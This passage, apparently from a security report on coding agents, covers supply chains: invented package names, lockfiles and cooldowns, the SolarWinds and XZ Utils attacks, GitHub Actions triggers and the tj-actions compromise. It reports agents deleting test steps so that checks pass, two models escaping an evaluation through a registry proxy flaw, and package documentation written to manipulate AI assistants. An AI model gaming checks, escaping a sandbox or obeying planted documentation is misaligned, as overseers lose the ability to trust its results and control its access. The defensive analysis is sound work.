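These rates may be too high or too low for today's agents. The models answered without looking anything up, whereas an agent can search the registry or correct itself after an install fails. More capable models have also come out since. On the other hand, the test questions had been public for over a year, so the models may have been trained on them.

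Looking packages up reduces the number of invented names but doesn't eliminate them. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), it cut the share of Python packages that were invented from 24.7% to 11.5%. Some of the eight models tested were very small, so the size of the improvement is more informative than the rates. Models also have more trouble with anything newer than their training data. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found that models named the wrong owner for 92.4% of a small set of recent GitHub projects, compared with 0.9% for projects from before 2019.

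#### Why checking that a package exists is not enough

The common advice to check that a package exists before installing it doesn't protect against a name that an attacker has already registered, as Spracklen and colleagues noted. The check catches only unregistered names, which would have failed to install anyway.

The name may also belong to a harmless package that doesn't do the job. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) gives the example of a developer who asks for a Python tool to extract tables from PDF files and is offered `tabula`. That package formats text tables and last had a release in 2012. The right one is `tabula-py`. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the wrong names that small local models produced already existed on PyPI, as lookalikes or low-quality packages. Churilov counted only names that did not exist when the model produced them, so the rate of wrong names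 is probably higher than the rate of invented ones.

Signed publishing doesn't solve this either, because attackers can sign packages that they own.

#### Has anyone been harmed?

The documented cases so far are mostly near misses and harmless demonstrations. Churilov tracked 2,282 invented names, of which 25 (roughly 1%) were registered within about six months. At least one of the registered packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some registrations may have been defensive. Churilov's list of the 104 shared names was public by mistake during this period, but those names were not registered more often than similar unpublished ones. The groups were so small that only a large effect would have been detectable.

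In January 2026 a researcher at Aikido found that instructions for coding agents in 237 repositories mentioned a nonexistent npm package, `react-codeshift`. Aikido thinks that a model invented the name while writing the instructions and that people then copied them without testing. The researcher registered the package before an attacker could, and it kept getting a couple of downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following the instructions.

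*AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes a larger test, in which researchers examined files that companies publish on their websites for AI tools to read. They found 120 sites whose files pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. They registered a handful of these names with test packages that only reported back. Within an hour they received a response from a machine at a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. They found from the records that coding agents had been involved in the installs. The agents installed these packages, whose names came from companies' own documentation, as readily as packages whose names a model had invented.

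Reports of actual malware are weaker. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) gives a second-hand account of an engineer at the software firm Softjourn whose agent recommended an invented package name that an attacker had registered. The engineer looked at the source, saw that the project was a few days old with hardly any downloads, and stopped. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* (2026) reports that `unused-imports`, a malicious package whose name models confuse with a real package's, still had about 233 downloads a week in early 2026. But npm had already put it under a security hold, which normally replaces the malicious code with an empty placeholder, so these downloads are evidence of continuing mistakes more than of continuing infections.

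None of these is a confirmed compromise that began with an invented name. The risk looks real but so far small compared with attacks on existing packages, which don't depend on a model making a mistake.

### Lockfile and advisory checks

The simplest defence is to stop the agent from choosing new packages or versions when it doesn't need to. *package security defenses for ai agents* (Nesbitt, 2026) recommends that agents install exactly what the lockfile lists and never regenerate it unless someone asks. If a task does need a new package, the agent should show the lockfile changes for review before it continues. A regenerated lockfile can run to thousands of lines, and few people will read them all, so it helps to have automatic tools check the changes too, for example by rejecting a package that comes from an unexpected address.

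Lockfile checks protect the versions a project already has, but they don't assess whether a new choice is a good one. Advisory checks do part of this by comparing each added or updated version with public databases of vulnerabilities and malicious packages, and they can block the pull request if there is a match. All 924 vulnerable versions in the study by Singla and colleagues had a published warning at the time, so a check with complete data could have flagged them all, and in most cases the agent could have switched to a patched version. Switching is also easier before the merge, because a major upgrade can take considerable work once the team has written code around an old version.

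The databases also list some malicious packages. Churilov found at least 23 packages that models still suggested after the registries had removed them for malware. But an advisory check can't detect an attack that nobody has reported yet, and new malicious packages appear constantly. GitHub published more than 6,500 warnings about npm malware in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day.

### Waiting periods

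Attacks that take over popular packages tend to be short. In September 2025, an attacker stole one npm maintainer's login and published malicious versions of `chalk`, `debug` and around a dozen other packages, which together are downloaded more than two billion times a week. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, npm removed them after roughly two hours. In March 2026, malicious versions of `axios`, a package for making web requests, were available for about three hours. A project that ignored releases less than a day old would have avoided both attacks.

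This is the idea behind a waiting period, or cooldown. The security researcher William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had a window of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked most of them. In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day wait Dependabot's default (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). The default matters because few projects had turned the feature on themselves. Tanaka and colleagues found it in 135 of 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot between July 2025 and the end of April 2026. None of the 135 dropped it entirely, which suggests it wasn't much of a burden.

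Dependabot's wait applies only to pull requests that Dependabot opens. An agent that runs an install command uses the package manager directly, so the wait has to be set there too. According to mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, pnpm, an alternative to npm, has had a one-day wait by default since version 11. Nesbitt lists npm and pip among the tools that offer a wait as a setting, while the package managers for Go and PHP had none. Like install-script approvals, the setting is often in a project file that agents can edit, so teams should probably set it somewhere the agent can't write.

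Waiting also delays security fixes, unless the tool makes an exception. Dependabot opens security updates immediately. Elixir's package manager lifts the wait automatically if the version in the lockfile has a known vulnerability. Rust's package manager, in a feature still being tested, instead makes the developer request the new version by number, which leaves a record in the lockfile.

Waiting before adopting new releases should still work against crude attacks even if everybody does it. GitHub expects maintainers, researchers and automated scanners to find malicious releases during the wait, and they can examine a package without using it in a real project. Datadog expects patient attackers to adapt by delaying the malicious behaviour until the wait is over, and code that does nothing at installation already takes longer to find. A waiting period also won't protect against an invented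 name that an attacker registered months ago, although it would have blocked the package in the Softjourn story.

Waiting periods keep out releases that are too new for anyone to have examined. Agents that choose outdated versions have more need of advisory checks, which keep out old releases with known faults.

### Curated registries

A stricter option is to let agents install only approved packages. Nesbitt suggests a company's private registry plus a short list of vetted public packages. An invented name then fails to install whether or not an attacker has registered it. Nesbitt also recommends logging these failures, which show which names models tend to invent.

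Linux distributions have worked in a similar way for decades. A new version of a library doesn't reach Fedora's users until a maintainer has updated the package and put it through a review and build process. In Debian, an upload normally spends two to ten days in the unstable version before it moves to testing. This process takes work and delays updates, and a small team may not be able to review hundreds of indirect dependencies. If the team approves whatever its agents request, the approved list gives little protection.

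An approved source can also serve a bad package. *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (Vuksan, 2026) describes a campaign called PromptMink, in which a coding agent added a malicious dependency to a cryptocurrency trading project. The package was real, and the attackers had written its documentation to persuade AI assistants. Vuksan argues for inspecting the contents of each package before it reaches the agent. His company, ReversingLabs, sells this kind of inspection, but the argument holds because a rule that permits an install doesn't check whether the package behaves as described.

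The server that delivers approved packages also needs protection. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a security evaluation through a previously unknown flaw in a package registry proxy, which was provided so that they could install tools. A team that puts such a proxy between its agents and the internet has to treat it as a possible escape route as well as a filter on incoming packages.

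## Build scripts and build servers: the SolarWinds and XZ Utils compromises

Pins, waiting periods and curated registries deal with a package after someone has published it. They don't show whether the publisher built it from the reviewed source code. Attackers exploited this gap in two well-documented cases. In 2020, they tampered with a SolarWinds product on the software company's build server. In 2024, a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a free compression tool, tampered with it through its build files. Neither case involved an AI agent, but both show that control of a build can give an attacker great influence over the software, and that a code reviewer may see little of the tampering.

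### SolarWinds: clean source, tampered product

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that lets an IT department monitor its whole network from one screen. Customers receive it as compiled updates, so they normally don't see the source code.

Nobody has established how the attackers got into SolarWinds. In May 2021, the company's *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* gave three likely routes: an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or a trick such as a phishing email. The update also showed that the attackers had been in SolarWinds' development systems and email since about January 2019, months before the company's original date for the first compromise, 4 September 2019 (Krebs on Security, 2021).

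According to NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, the SolarWinds attackers began with a trial in September 2019, writing a few lines of code that only checked whether a computer had a 32-bit or 64-bit processor. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* describes test changes in the October 2019 release of Orion. Nobody noticed the changes, so the attackers knew they could get their own code into an official release.

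In February 2020 the attackers came back with a tool that investigators named Sunspot. According to *SUNSPOT*, a report by CrowdStrike, one of the firms that investigated the attack for SolarWinds, the tool ran on the build server and waited for a build of Orion to start. It then gave the compiler a backdoored version of one source file and restored the original when the build ended, without changing the source code repository. The attackers had added several safeguards to stop the swap from breaking the build, because a failed build would have made the developers investigate.

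SolarWinds then signed the finished updates as usual. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether someone tampered with it before signing. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) found several tampered updates on SolarWinds' download site, signed between March and May 2020. A signature check would have correctly confirmed that these updates came from SolarWinds.

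#### Who received the update and who was hacked

Far more organisations received the backdoor than the attackers exploited. According to Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*, SolarWinds notified about 33,000 Orion customers, and its records showed up to 18,000 downloads of the affected versions. Some of those customers never installed the update. Others installed it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor couldn't contact the attackers.

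By May 2021 SolarWinds estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through the backdoor, or at most about one in 180 of those who might have downloaded it. The estimate relied on a sample of network records, and SolarWinds had an interest in a low number, but the company said its figure was consistent with estimates from the US government and outside researchers. A month earlier its chief executive had given NPR a slightly higher figure, about 100 companies and a dozen government agencies. The known victims included Microsoft, the US Treasury and the Pentagon.

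The number is probably low mainly because the attackers were selective. The White House attributed the attack to Russian intelligence, which Russia denies, and the attackers seem to have picked targets worth spying on. They could presumably have broken into many of the other customers with connected servers too.

FireEye found that the backdoor could transfer files, run programs and disable services on the machine where Orion was installed. From there the attackers used stolen credentials to move to other machines. They removed their code from SolarWinds' build systems in June 2020, after about four months of tampered builds. Customers kept running the versions they had already installed, so the attackers had access until December.

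#### Where the tampering was visible

The backdoor was never in Orion's repository, so reviewing the code there would not have revealed it. The altered source file existed only on the build server during a build. To detect it, SolarWinds would have had to monitor that server for source files that changed during compilation. NPR reports that companies like SolarWinds typically audited their code before starting a build, and the attackers swapped the file after that point.

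The backdoor was also in the finished program and stayed there for as long as the program was installed. Several investigators came close to finding it. In July 2020 the security firm Volexity traced suspicious activity on a client's computers to what might have been a bad Orion update, but didn't think it had enough evidence to tell SolarWinds. That autumn another firm, Palo Alto Networks, found a backdoor that seemed to come from Orion. Palo Alto Networks and SolarWinds investigated it together, but closed the case without identifying a supply-chain attack.

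Wired's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever* describes a third case, in which a team from the US Justice Department contacted SolarWinds and pointed to a specific file. The company's engineers couldn't find a vulnerability in their code, possibly because they were searching the source code, which didn't contain the backdoor.

FireEye discovered the attack because it was a victim. A member of its security team noticed that an employee seemed to have registered a second phone on the company's network. The team member called the employee and learned that the phone wasn't his. Over the following weeks FireEye traced the intrusion to Orion. It then decompiled the program, turning the compiled code back into something a person can read, and found the backdoor. It told SolarWinds on 12 December 2020.

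SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, each with different login credentials, and compares the results. An attacker would have to tamper with all three in the same way to avoid detection. Reproducible builds rely on a similar comparison, and an independent build from the clean source would probably have exposed Sunspot.

### XZ Utils: a trigger outside the repository

XZ Utils compresses files, and many other Linux programs use its library, liblzma. Lasse Collin maintained the project as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) uses public emails and code changes to reconstruct how someone using the name Jia Tan gained control of its releases.

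| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch |
| April to June 2022 | Two strangers complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share or hand over the project |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan could change the repository directly |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan published a release for the first time |
| 23 February 2024 | Jia Tan added the backdoor to the repository, disguised as test files |
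| 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan published version 5.6.0, with the trigger in the release archive |
| 9 March 2024 | Jia Tan published version 5.6.1, with an updated backdoor |
| 28 March 2024 | The software engineer Andres Freund privately warned Debian |
| 29 March 2024 | Freund warned the public |

The strangers' email addresses never appeared anywhere else, even in data breaches, so Cox thinks they were probably fakes. Their complaints were effective because they were partly true. Collin had already said he lacked the time to keep up, and Jia Tan was doing useful work. In November 2021 Jia Tan had sent a patch for an apparent problem with reproducible builds.

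After gaining control, Jia Tan changed settings as well as code. In March 2023 they edited the configuration of a Google service that automatically tests open-source projects, so that it would send its bug reports to them. In July they changed the service's test builds to turn off a library feature that the backdoor later needed. Cox notes that the second change may have been innocent.

#### The repository and the release archive

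Many projects written in C publish each version as a release archive, a single compressed file that distributions download and build from. The archive usually contains files that are missing from the repository, because a maintainer runs tools before publishing that generate a setup script and copy in supporting files. According to an FAQ that CIRCL republished, this saves everyone downstream from running those tools. A difference between the archive and the repository is therefore not suspicious in itself.

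Jia Tan put the backdoor in the repository, compressed and scrambled inside test files. Jia Tan also added one extra build file to the archive, with a few added lines that started the attack. When a distribution built the library from the archive, those lines ran during setup and extracted a script from the test files. The script changed the build instructions to include the backdoor in the finished library.

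Neither half would have done anything by itself. In *xz backdoor*, Collin (writing as Larhzu) confirms that the trigger was never in the repository and that the test files are harmless without it, so he and others decided not to erase them from the project's history. Jia Tan had created and signed both backdoored archives, so their signatures were valid, like those on the Orion updates.

The script also added the backdoor only when someone was building a package for certain kinds of Linux distribution on an ordinary 64-bit computer. A developer who compiled the same archive for personal use would probably have got a clean library. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, thought this restriction was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

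#### How a slow login exposed the backdoor

The attackers were targeting the SSH server, the program that lets people log in to a computer remotely. The usual version, OpenSSH, doesn't use liblzma, the compression library that contained the backdoor. But Debian and several other distributions modify OpenSSH to work with systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, and systemd's library used liblzma at the time. The modified SSH server therefore loaded the backdoor along with liblzma. Someone with the right key could then run any command on the machine without logging in.

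Freund was using Debian's unstable version, which receives new software first. Over several weeks he noticed that SSH logins were using a lot of processor time and that Valgrind, a tool that finds memory errors, was reporting errors in liblzma. He timed a login with a nonexistent username, which the server would refuse in any case. The attempt took 0.3 seconds with the old library and 0.8 with the new one. During the extra half second, the backdoor was searching through data in the SSH server's memory as it set itself up.

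Freund, who said he was not a security researcher, traced the slow logins to the compression library liblzma. He compared runs in which the backdoor was active with runs in which it wasn't, to find where the program's behaviour diverged. He first assumed that someone had compromised Debian's copy, then found the same fault in the XZ project's own archives.

Users of Red Hat's distributions had also seen symptoms, in the form of Valgrind errors that started on 4 March. Four days later Jia Tan published a supposed fix as a distraction. Jia Tan made the real fix the next day by replacing the two test files, and said the new versions would be easier to recreate.

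On 29 February, a developer proposed that systemd's library should stop loading liblzma, which would have cut the backdoor off from the SSH server. Cox mentions speculation that this proposal pushed the attackers to move faster. If so, this unrelated clean-up of dependencies may have contributed to the mistakes that exposed them.

#### How far it got

The backdoor could have reached a huge number of servers, because Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora all connected SSH to liblzma in this way, but it mainly reached pre-release versions. It was in Debian unstable from 26 February, Debian testing from 5 March, and a beta of Fedora 40. Red Hat reported that it affected only a small number of systems in a few leading-edge distributions. Jia Tan was still trying to spread it on 28 March, when they asked Ubuntu to adopt version 5.6.1.

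The backdoored releases were therefore public for about five weeks, while nearly 28 months passed between Jia Tan's first patch and the attack. Deleting the releases was fairly quick, but checking what else they might have affected took longer. Debian went back to an older version and rebuilt its build machines, presumably in case the backdoor had spread to them. Red Hat reinstalled its own machines that had run the affected Fedora versions. Collin published clean releases two months later, on 29 May.

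#### What a reviewer could have seen

Unlike in the SolarWinds case, both halves of the XZ Utils attack were public. The trigger was in the archives, and Debian had imported their contents into its own public repository, where Freund could link to the exact line. A packager could have compared the extra build file with the standard copy that other projects use. CIRCL's FAQ describes the two files as wildly different.

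But a packager who made the comparison might still have accepted the changes. *The xz attack shell script* (2024), Cox's analysis of the build step, calls them fairly plausible. They raised the file's version number, updated the copyright year and added a few lines that were hard to understand but didn't look out of place.

Reviewers of the repository had less evidence. They could see that Jia Tan had set the repository to ignore the build file, but Collin notes that this was correct, because the project's tools generate that file along with several similar ones. They could also have asked why a memory error in a library had gone away after a change to its test files. That was probably the best clue in the repository, but only someone who knew that the previous day's supposed fix had done nothing could have noticed it.

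It was also unclear who was responsible for the task. People who followed the project read its repository, which didn't contain the trigger, and the distributions received an archive from a maintainer the project trusted. Arch Linux, another distribution, responded by building XZ from the repository instead of the archive. Reproducible builds would not have been enough, since two honest builders who start from the same compromised archive get the same compromised library.

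### Why build scripts are hard to read

A C program has to compile on many different systems, so its build usually starts with a script that checks what the machine offers. XZ, like many older projects, creates that script with Autoconf. Developers write a short template in M4, a 1970s macro language in which a short name stands for a longer piece of text, and Autoconf expands it into a long shell script. Running the script creates the Makefile, which contains the build commands.

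A single line may therefore pass through three languages, each with its own rules about spaces and quotation marks. A reviewer who knows C well may not know any of them. Few people read the generated script, because it is long and nobody wrote it by hand. After the attack, the original author of GNU M4, the version of M4 that Autoconf uses, wrote that M4 "always was horrible".

In files like these, legitimate lines are often as cryptic as malicious ones, so the usual advice to question any code you can't understand doesn't help much. The attack script also scattered its additions through the Makefile, where nobody would see them together.

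Build scripts also tend to fail silently. Many of their checks compile a tiny test program. If it compiles, the script switches a feature on, and if it doesn't, the script treats the feature as missing from the system and continues. In February 2024 Jia Tan added a stray full stop to one of these test programs, so it could never compile. The affected builds then left out Landlock, a security feature that limits what a program can do if someone takes it over, and reported no error. The change was in the repository, where anyone could read it, but Cox thinks Collin, who is listed as the committer, probably missed the full stop.

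Test files pose a different problem because they often have no readable source to review. A compression library needs damaged and unusual compressed files to check how it handles them. Long before Jia Tan arrived, XZ's documentation explained that people had made many of these files by hand, byte by byte, and that no better source existed, so a few more of them looked routine.

It is less clear whether the project's tests used the new files. Freund wrote that version 5.6.0 didn't use them for any tests. But Collin wrote in his review of Jia Tan's work, on the Tukaani website, that the test script automatically tries to decompress every file in the folder. Collin knows the script better, so he is probably right. If so, checking that every test file has a test would not have exposed the attack. A stricter rule would require a program that generates each file. Collin seems to favour this, as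 he mentions leaving room for "proper files along with a generator program".

After the attack, many people called for projects to replace Autoconf with a newer build tool such as CMake or Meson. Weinberg doubted that these tools were readable enough to get people to review build changes carefully enough to catch an insider. The stray full stop supports this doubt, because it was in a CMake file. Simpler languages and fewer generated files would still make build changes easier to review, but they would help only if someone reviewed the changes.

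### What carries over to agents

Jia Tan did make good contributions. Collin reviewed the changes one by one and marked most of them "OK", sometimes noting a small bug or a difference in style. Anyone judging Jia Tan by their code would have been right to consider them a capable contributor, but that trust then extended to build files and release archives that hardly anyone checked. The same could happen with an agent. A team that has merged hundreds of good changes from an agent has learned a lot about the agent's ordinary code but much less about its occasional edits to build scripts.

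Collin's review also shows how easy it is to leave configuration out. He writes that he never reviewed anything in the project's `.github` folder, where GitHub projects keep their CI workflows, even though he was looking for sabotage by a known attacker. A busy reviewer might well skip the same folder in an ordinary pull request.

Collin had more patches than he could handle, and the person who offered to help was the attacker. Maintainers who use agents to get through a backlog are in a similar position, except that the agent usually has no hidden aim. If they also let the agent generate the release archive, they should compare the archive with the repository, because reviewing the agent's pull requests won't cover files that exist only in the archive.

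SolarWinds is a less direct comparison, because the attackers didn't need to change any build configuration. It is most relevant to agents that can run commands on a build server. Such an agent could alter a file during a build and leave no trace in the repository, so reviewers of pull requests would not see the change. Most agents don't need this access, and a team can let them propose changes but run the builds on a separate machine that the agents can't log in to.

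Much of what made these attacks succeed is absent when an agent makes an ordinary error, such as picking a bad version. Human attackers planned both attacks over a year or more. They tested their methods, hid their tracks and reacted to events, as Jia Tan did with the false Valgrind fix. Neither case is evidence of how often an agent would attempt sabotage. Many agents start each task with little memory of the last one, which would make a two-year campaign difficult, although one agent has already tried to win a maintainer's approval.

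Jia Tan had to win Collin's trust and took 14 months to get from a first patch to direct control of the repository. An agent may not need that long, because a developer who gives it their own permissions gives it the same level of access on the first day.

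## CI workflows and container images

An agent's changes can run on the build server even if the agent has no access to it. On GitHub, opening a pull request is often enough to make a CI server download and run the proposed code before anyone has read it. The damage a bad change could do there depends on which version of the workflow file GitHub uses and which credentials the run receives.

### What happens when a change reaches the CI server

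Suppose the Hello World team has one workflow that runs the tests on every pull request and another that publishes a new package and container image after each merge. When an agent opens a pull request, GitHub finds the workflows that respond to that event and chooses which version of each workflow file to use. It then starts a clean virtual machine, issues a token for the repository and runs the steps in the file, which usually fetch the code, install the dependencies and run the tests. The result appears on the pull request as a green tick or a red cross.

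Engineers call the event that starts a workflow its trigger. The choice of trigger matters a great deal for security:

| Trigger | Where the workflow file comes from | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| `push` | The commit that someone pushed | Repository token and stored secrets |
| `pull_request`, from a branch of the same repository | A trial merge of the proposed change | Repository token and stored secrets |
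| `pull_request`, from a fork | A trial merge of the proposed change | Read-only token, no other secrets |
| `pull_request_target` | The project's default branch | Repository token, often with write access, and stored secrets |

GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that GitHub runs a fork's workflow file without secrets because the fork's owner controls every file in it, including the workflows. GitHub gives a `pull_request_target` run more trust because it uses the workflow file from the default branch, which outsiders can't edit. An agent that works for a team member usually pushes to a branch of the team's own repository. Unless the team has added restrictions, a workflow the agent has edited can then run with the repository's secrets before anyone reviews the edit.

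Unlike the temporary repository token, stored secrets are often long-lived keys to cloud accounts and package registries, as OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* warns. A thief can use these keys until someone revokes them. They also tend to be available to jobs that don't need them. In *What's coming to our GitHub Actions 2026 security roadmap*, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that secrets were scoped to a whole repository or organisation, which made them hard to use safely, and announced plans for narrower scopes.

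A workflow run can publish wherever its credentials are valid. With enough permissions, the repository token lets it add commits, create releases and upload container images to GitHub's registry. A stored key or a trusted-publishing arrangement lets it publish to npm or PyPI as well. Nesbitt's *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) describes a compromised workflow that, without any maintainer's approval, put a credential-stealing package on PyPI and a matching container image on GitHub's registry within ten minutes.

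Loose permissions are common in CI workflows. In *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026), Nesbitt reports that zizmor, a workflow scanner, flagged 102,235 repositories behind PyPI packages for overly broad permissions and 7,025 for triggers it classes as dangerous. Nesbitt treats these numbers as upper bounds on what an attacker could exploit, because the scanner has no access to repository settings that may block an attack.

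### The circular check

If one of the Hello World tests fails and the team asks an agent to get the build passing, the agent could fix the program or delete the test step from the workflow file. GitHub would show a green tick in both cases, because a `pull_request` run uses the edited workflow file.

Soualhi and Suleiman call it a circular verification failure when a pull request changes the workflow that is supposed to check it. They conclude that a passing result then gives no independent assurance. This is slightly too strong, since an edit to the publishing job may leave the tests in another job as informative as before. But someone has to read the edit to know that, and people rely on a passing result partly to avoid reading the changes.

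Agents change CI files often enough for the risks to matter. When their pull requests changed application code and exactly one infrastructure file, that file was a CI file in 74.1% of cases in Soualhi and Suleiman's larger dataset and 65.9% in the smaller one. Many such pull requests merge without comment, so some of them may get only automated checks.

The workflow file also determines only part of what the test runs. Its test step might be `make test`, which runs whatever commands the Makefile contains, and the Makefile comes from the pull request too. An agent can therefore change what a passing check means without editing the workflow, by changing the Makefile, the test command in `package.json` or the tests themselves. Rules that protect only the workflow folder don't cover these edits.

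### Settings that break the circle

The most direct remedy is to keep the workflow that determines whether a pull request can merge where the pull request can't edit it. On GitHub's enterprise plan, an organisation can require a workflow from a separate repository to pass before anyone merges. That workflow needs its own test commands, and preferably its own copy of the most important tests. Otherwise it will still run the pull request's Makefile and base its result on that.

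GitHub's documentation warns against using `pull_request_target` to test proposed changes. The pull request can't change the workflow file, but the run has access to secrets, and testing a change means running its code. A stranger's build script, test command or dependency would then run with the project's own credentials. Even `npm install` can be enough to run such code. GitHub recommends running the proposed code in a workflow without secrets and leaving anything that needs them to a separate workflow, which should treat the test run's output as untrusted data.

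Many projects have made this mistake. To make it harder to repeat, GitHub released a version of its standard component for fetching code in June 2026 that refuses the most common unsafe cases, and it planned to add the same protection to older versions in July (GitHub, *Safer pull_request_target defaults for GitHub Actions checkout*, 2026). The protection doesn't cover code that a workflow fetches by other means.

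GitHub then announced a broader block in *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026). From that date, public repositories would stop running workflows with this trigger unless a policy explicitly allowed them. GitHub had first planned the change for 2 November, and it held two-hour trial blocks on 9 and 16 November so that maintainers could see what would break. Private repositories keep the old behaviour. The Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, acted before the deadline. In *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, Fiedler and Larson (2026) report removing the dangerous triggers from its GitHub organisations and applying policies to block them.

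Administrators can also restrict who starts a workflow. By default, anyone who can write to a repository can trigger its workflows, and for most triggers GitHub runs the version of the workflow file in the triggering commit. GitHub's *Control who and what triggers GitHub Actions workflows* (2026) describes new rules that administrators keep outside the workflow file and that GitHub checks before each run. The rules can name individual users, roles or automated accounts, including Copilot. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) reports that the feature left its trial phase on 17 September 2026 and that the rules can now apply to a single workflow file. A team could therefore let an agent trigger the tests but not the publishing workflow.

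These rules limit what a bad edit can do, but they don't make a passing test more trustworthy, because they control whether a workflow starts and not what it checks. They also depend on GitHub detecting that an agent is involved. Many agents work under a developer's account, so rules based on account names give them the same rights as the developer. An agent with an administrator's login might be able to change the rules.

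A team can protect its most valuable secrets by storing them in a GitHub environment, a named group of secrets with its own conditions for release. For example, the environment can require that the run come from the default branch or that a named person approve it. For pull requests, GitHub now checks the branch condition against the code reference that runs (*Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). Previously the check could depend on the name of the proposed branch, which the contributor chooses. A `pull_request_target` run counts as coming from the default branch, so it passes a condition that allows only that branch. Requiring a person's approval is the more useful safeguard for those workflows.

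Setting the repository token to read-only by default is worthwhile, but someone with write access to the repository can edit the workflow file to restore the token's write permissions. Requiring a designated person to approve changes to workflow files would catch that edit before it is merged, but the edited workflow could already have run in a test on a branch in the team's repository.

#### Leaks between workflows through the cache

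Separate workflows can still affect each other through the build cache, where CI jobs save downloaded or compiled files to speed up later runs. If a test workflow with few permissions can write to a cache that the publishing workflow reads, malicious files can pass from the test workflow to the publishing workflow. In December 2024, attackers compromised the workflows of Ultralytics, a Python project for computer vision, and poisoned its build cache. Malicious releases then appeared on PyPI, as Fiedler and Larson recount.

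Since June 2026, GitHub has given less trusted triggers read-only access to the shared cache by default. A team can undo this for a particular job with one setting in the workflow file, which is another reason to read agents' edits to these files closely.

### tj-actions: one component, thousands of workflows

A risky change can also come from outside the project's own repository. In March 2025, attackers changed what thousands of workflows did, without editing any of them, by taking over `tj-actions/changed-files`, a free component that reports which files a pull request has changed. Heaton (2026), in *Tags move, so lock what your build pipeline runs*, thinks they most likely used a stolen token belonging to a project bot.

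A workflow usually calls such a component by a tag, such as `v45`. A tag is a label that the component's owner can move to another commit, although it looks like a fixed version number. According to the official vulnerability record, reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066*, the attackers pointed the tags from `v1` to `v45.0.7` at a single malicious commit on 14 and 15 March. Workflows that then called any of these tags ran the attackers' code, which exposed the workflows' secrets in their build logs. Other GitHub users can generally read the logs of a public repository.

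The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reported in *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025) that the exposed secrets included access keys, GitHub tokens, npm tokens and private encryption keys. The maintainers fixed the component in version 46.0.1, but even after upgrading, owners of leaked keys had to replace them.

The number of affected projects is less certain. According to a news headline listed in Vumetric's *CISA Warns of Active Exploitation in GitHub Action Supply Chain Compromise* (2025), more than 23,000 repositories were at risk. CISA's alert gives no figure for how many used the component or how many leaked secrets. The number that leaked secrets is probably much smaller, because a leak required an affected workflow to run while the tags pointed at the malicious commit and to have access to secrets.

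#### Who was protected by pinning

Projects that had already pinned the component to the full hash of an earlier commit were safe, since moving a tag doesn't change which commit a hash identifies, but projects that had pinned it to an exact version tag were not. A tag like `v45.0.7` is easy to mistake for a strict pin because it looks like `flask==3.0.2`. Replacing a published version in a package registry is much harder than moving a tag, but the protection has gaps. PyPI, for example, accepts additional files for an existing release for up to 14 days (Schütze, 2026, *Securing Python projects from supply-chain attacks*).

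As with packages, a hash pin can preserve a bad choice. A developer, update bot or agent that looked up the commit for `v45` during the attack could have pinned the malicious one. The waiting periods that teams use for packages would help here too.

Another gap is that a hash fixes only the component it names. If that component calls others by tag, their owners can still move those tags, as Heaton points out. GitHub addressed this in October 2026 with workflow lockfiles, which record a commit for every component, including those that other components call. GitHub then runs those commits even if the tags move. Administrators can make the lockfiles mandatory, and Dependabot updates the matching entry when it proposes a new version, according to GitHub's *GitHub Actions workflow lockfiles are generally available* (2026).

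A workflow lockfile would have protected any tj-actions user who had created one before the attack. GitHub's announcement, *GitHub Actions workflow lockfiles in public preview* (2026), advised teams to review components before locking them. The lockfile is an ordinary file in the workflow folder, so an agent that can edit workflows can probably regenerate it.

Projects will take time to adopt these lockfiles. In May 2026, Nesbitt counted 85,774 PyPI repositories with unpinned components. Agents have learned from public code in which tags are normal, so they may well write tags unless told not to. Measuring how often they do would be useful.

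### How container images inherit their contents

Tags cause a similar problem in container images, but an image also keeps a copy of its base as it was at build time.

Suppose that on Monday the tag `ubuntu:22.04` points to an image that contains a vulnerable library, and the Hello World team builds its own image from it. On Tuesday the publisher fixes the library and moves the tag to a new image. The Hello World image still contains the old library, so the team has to rebuild it and replace the copies already on its servers. Teams that base their own images on the Hello World image have to wait for the new version and then rebuild too.

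The same delay applies to malicious faults, and it can last months if nobody records which images depend on which.

Pinning the base image to its digest, or hash, stops the publisher from changing it between builds. An image contains its own base and all of its libraries, so one digest fixes everything beneath the team's Dockerfile, whereas pinning a package doesn't fix the versions of its dependencies.

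Pinning a base image by digest doesn't pin the packages the Dockerfile adds, such as a Flask install with a version range. Teams that want the same contents in every build also need a lockfile for those packages.

#### What is known about agents' container files

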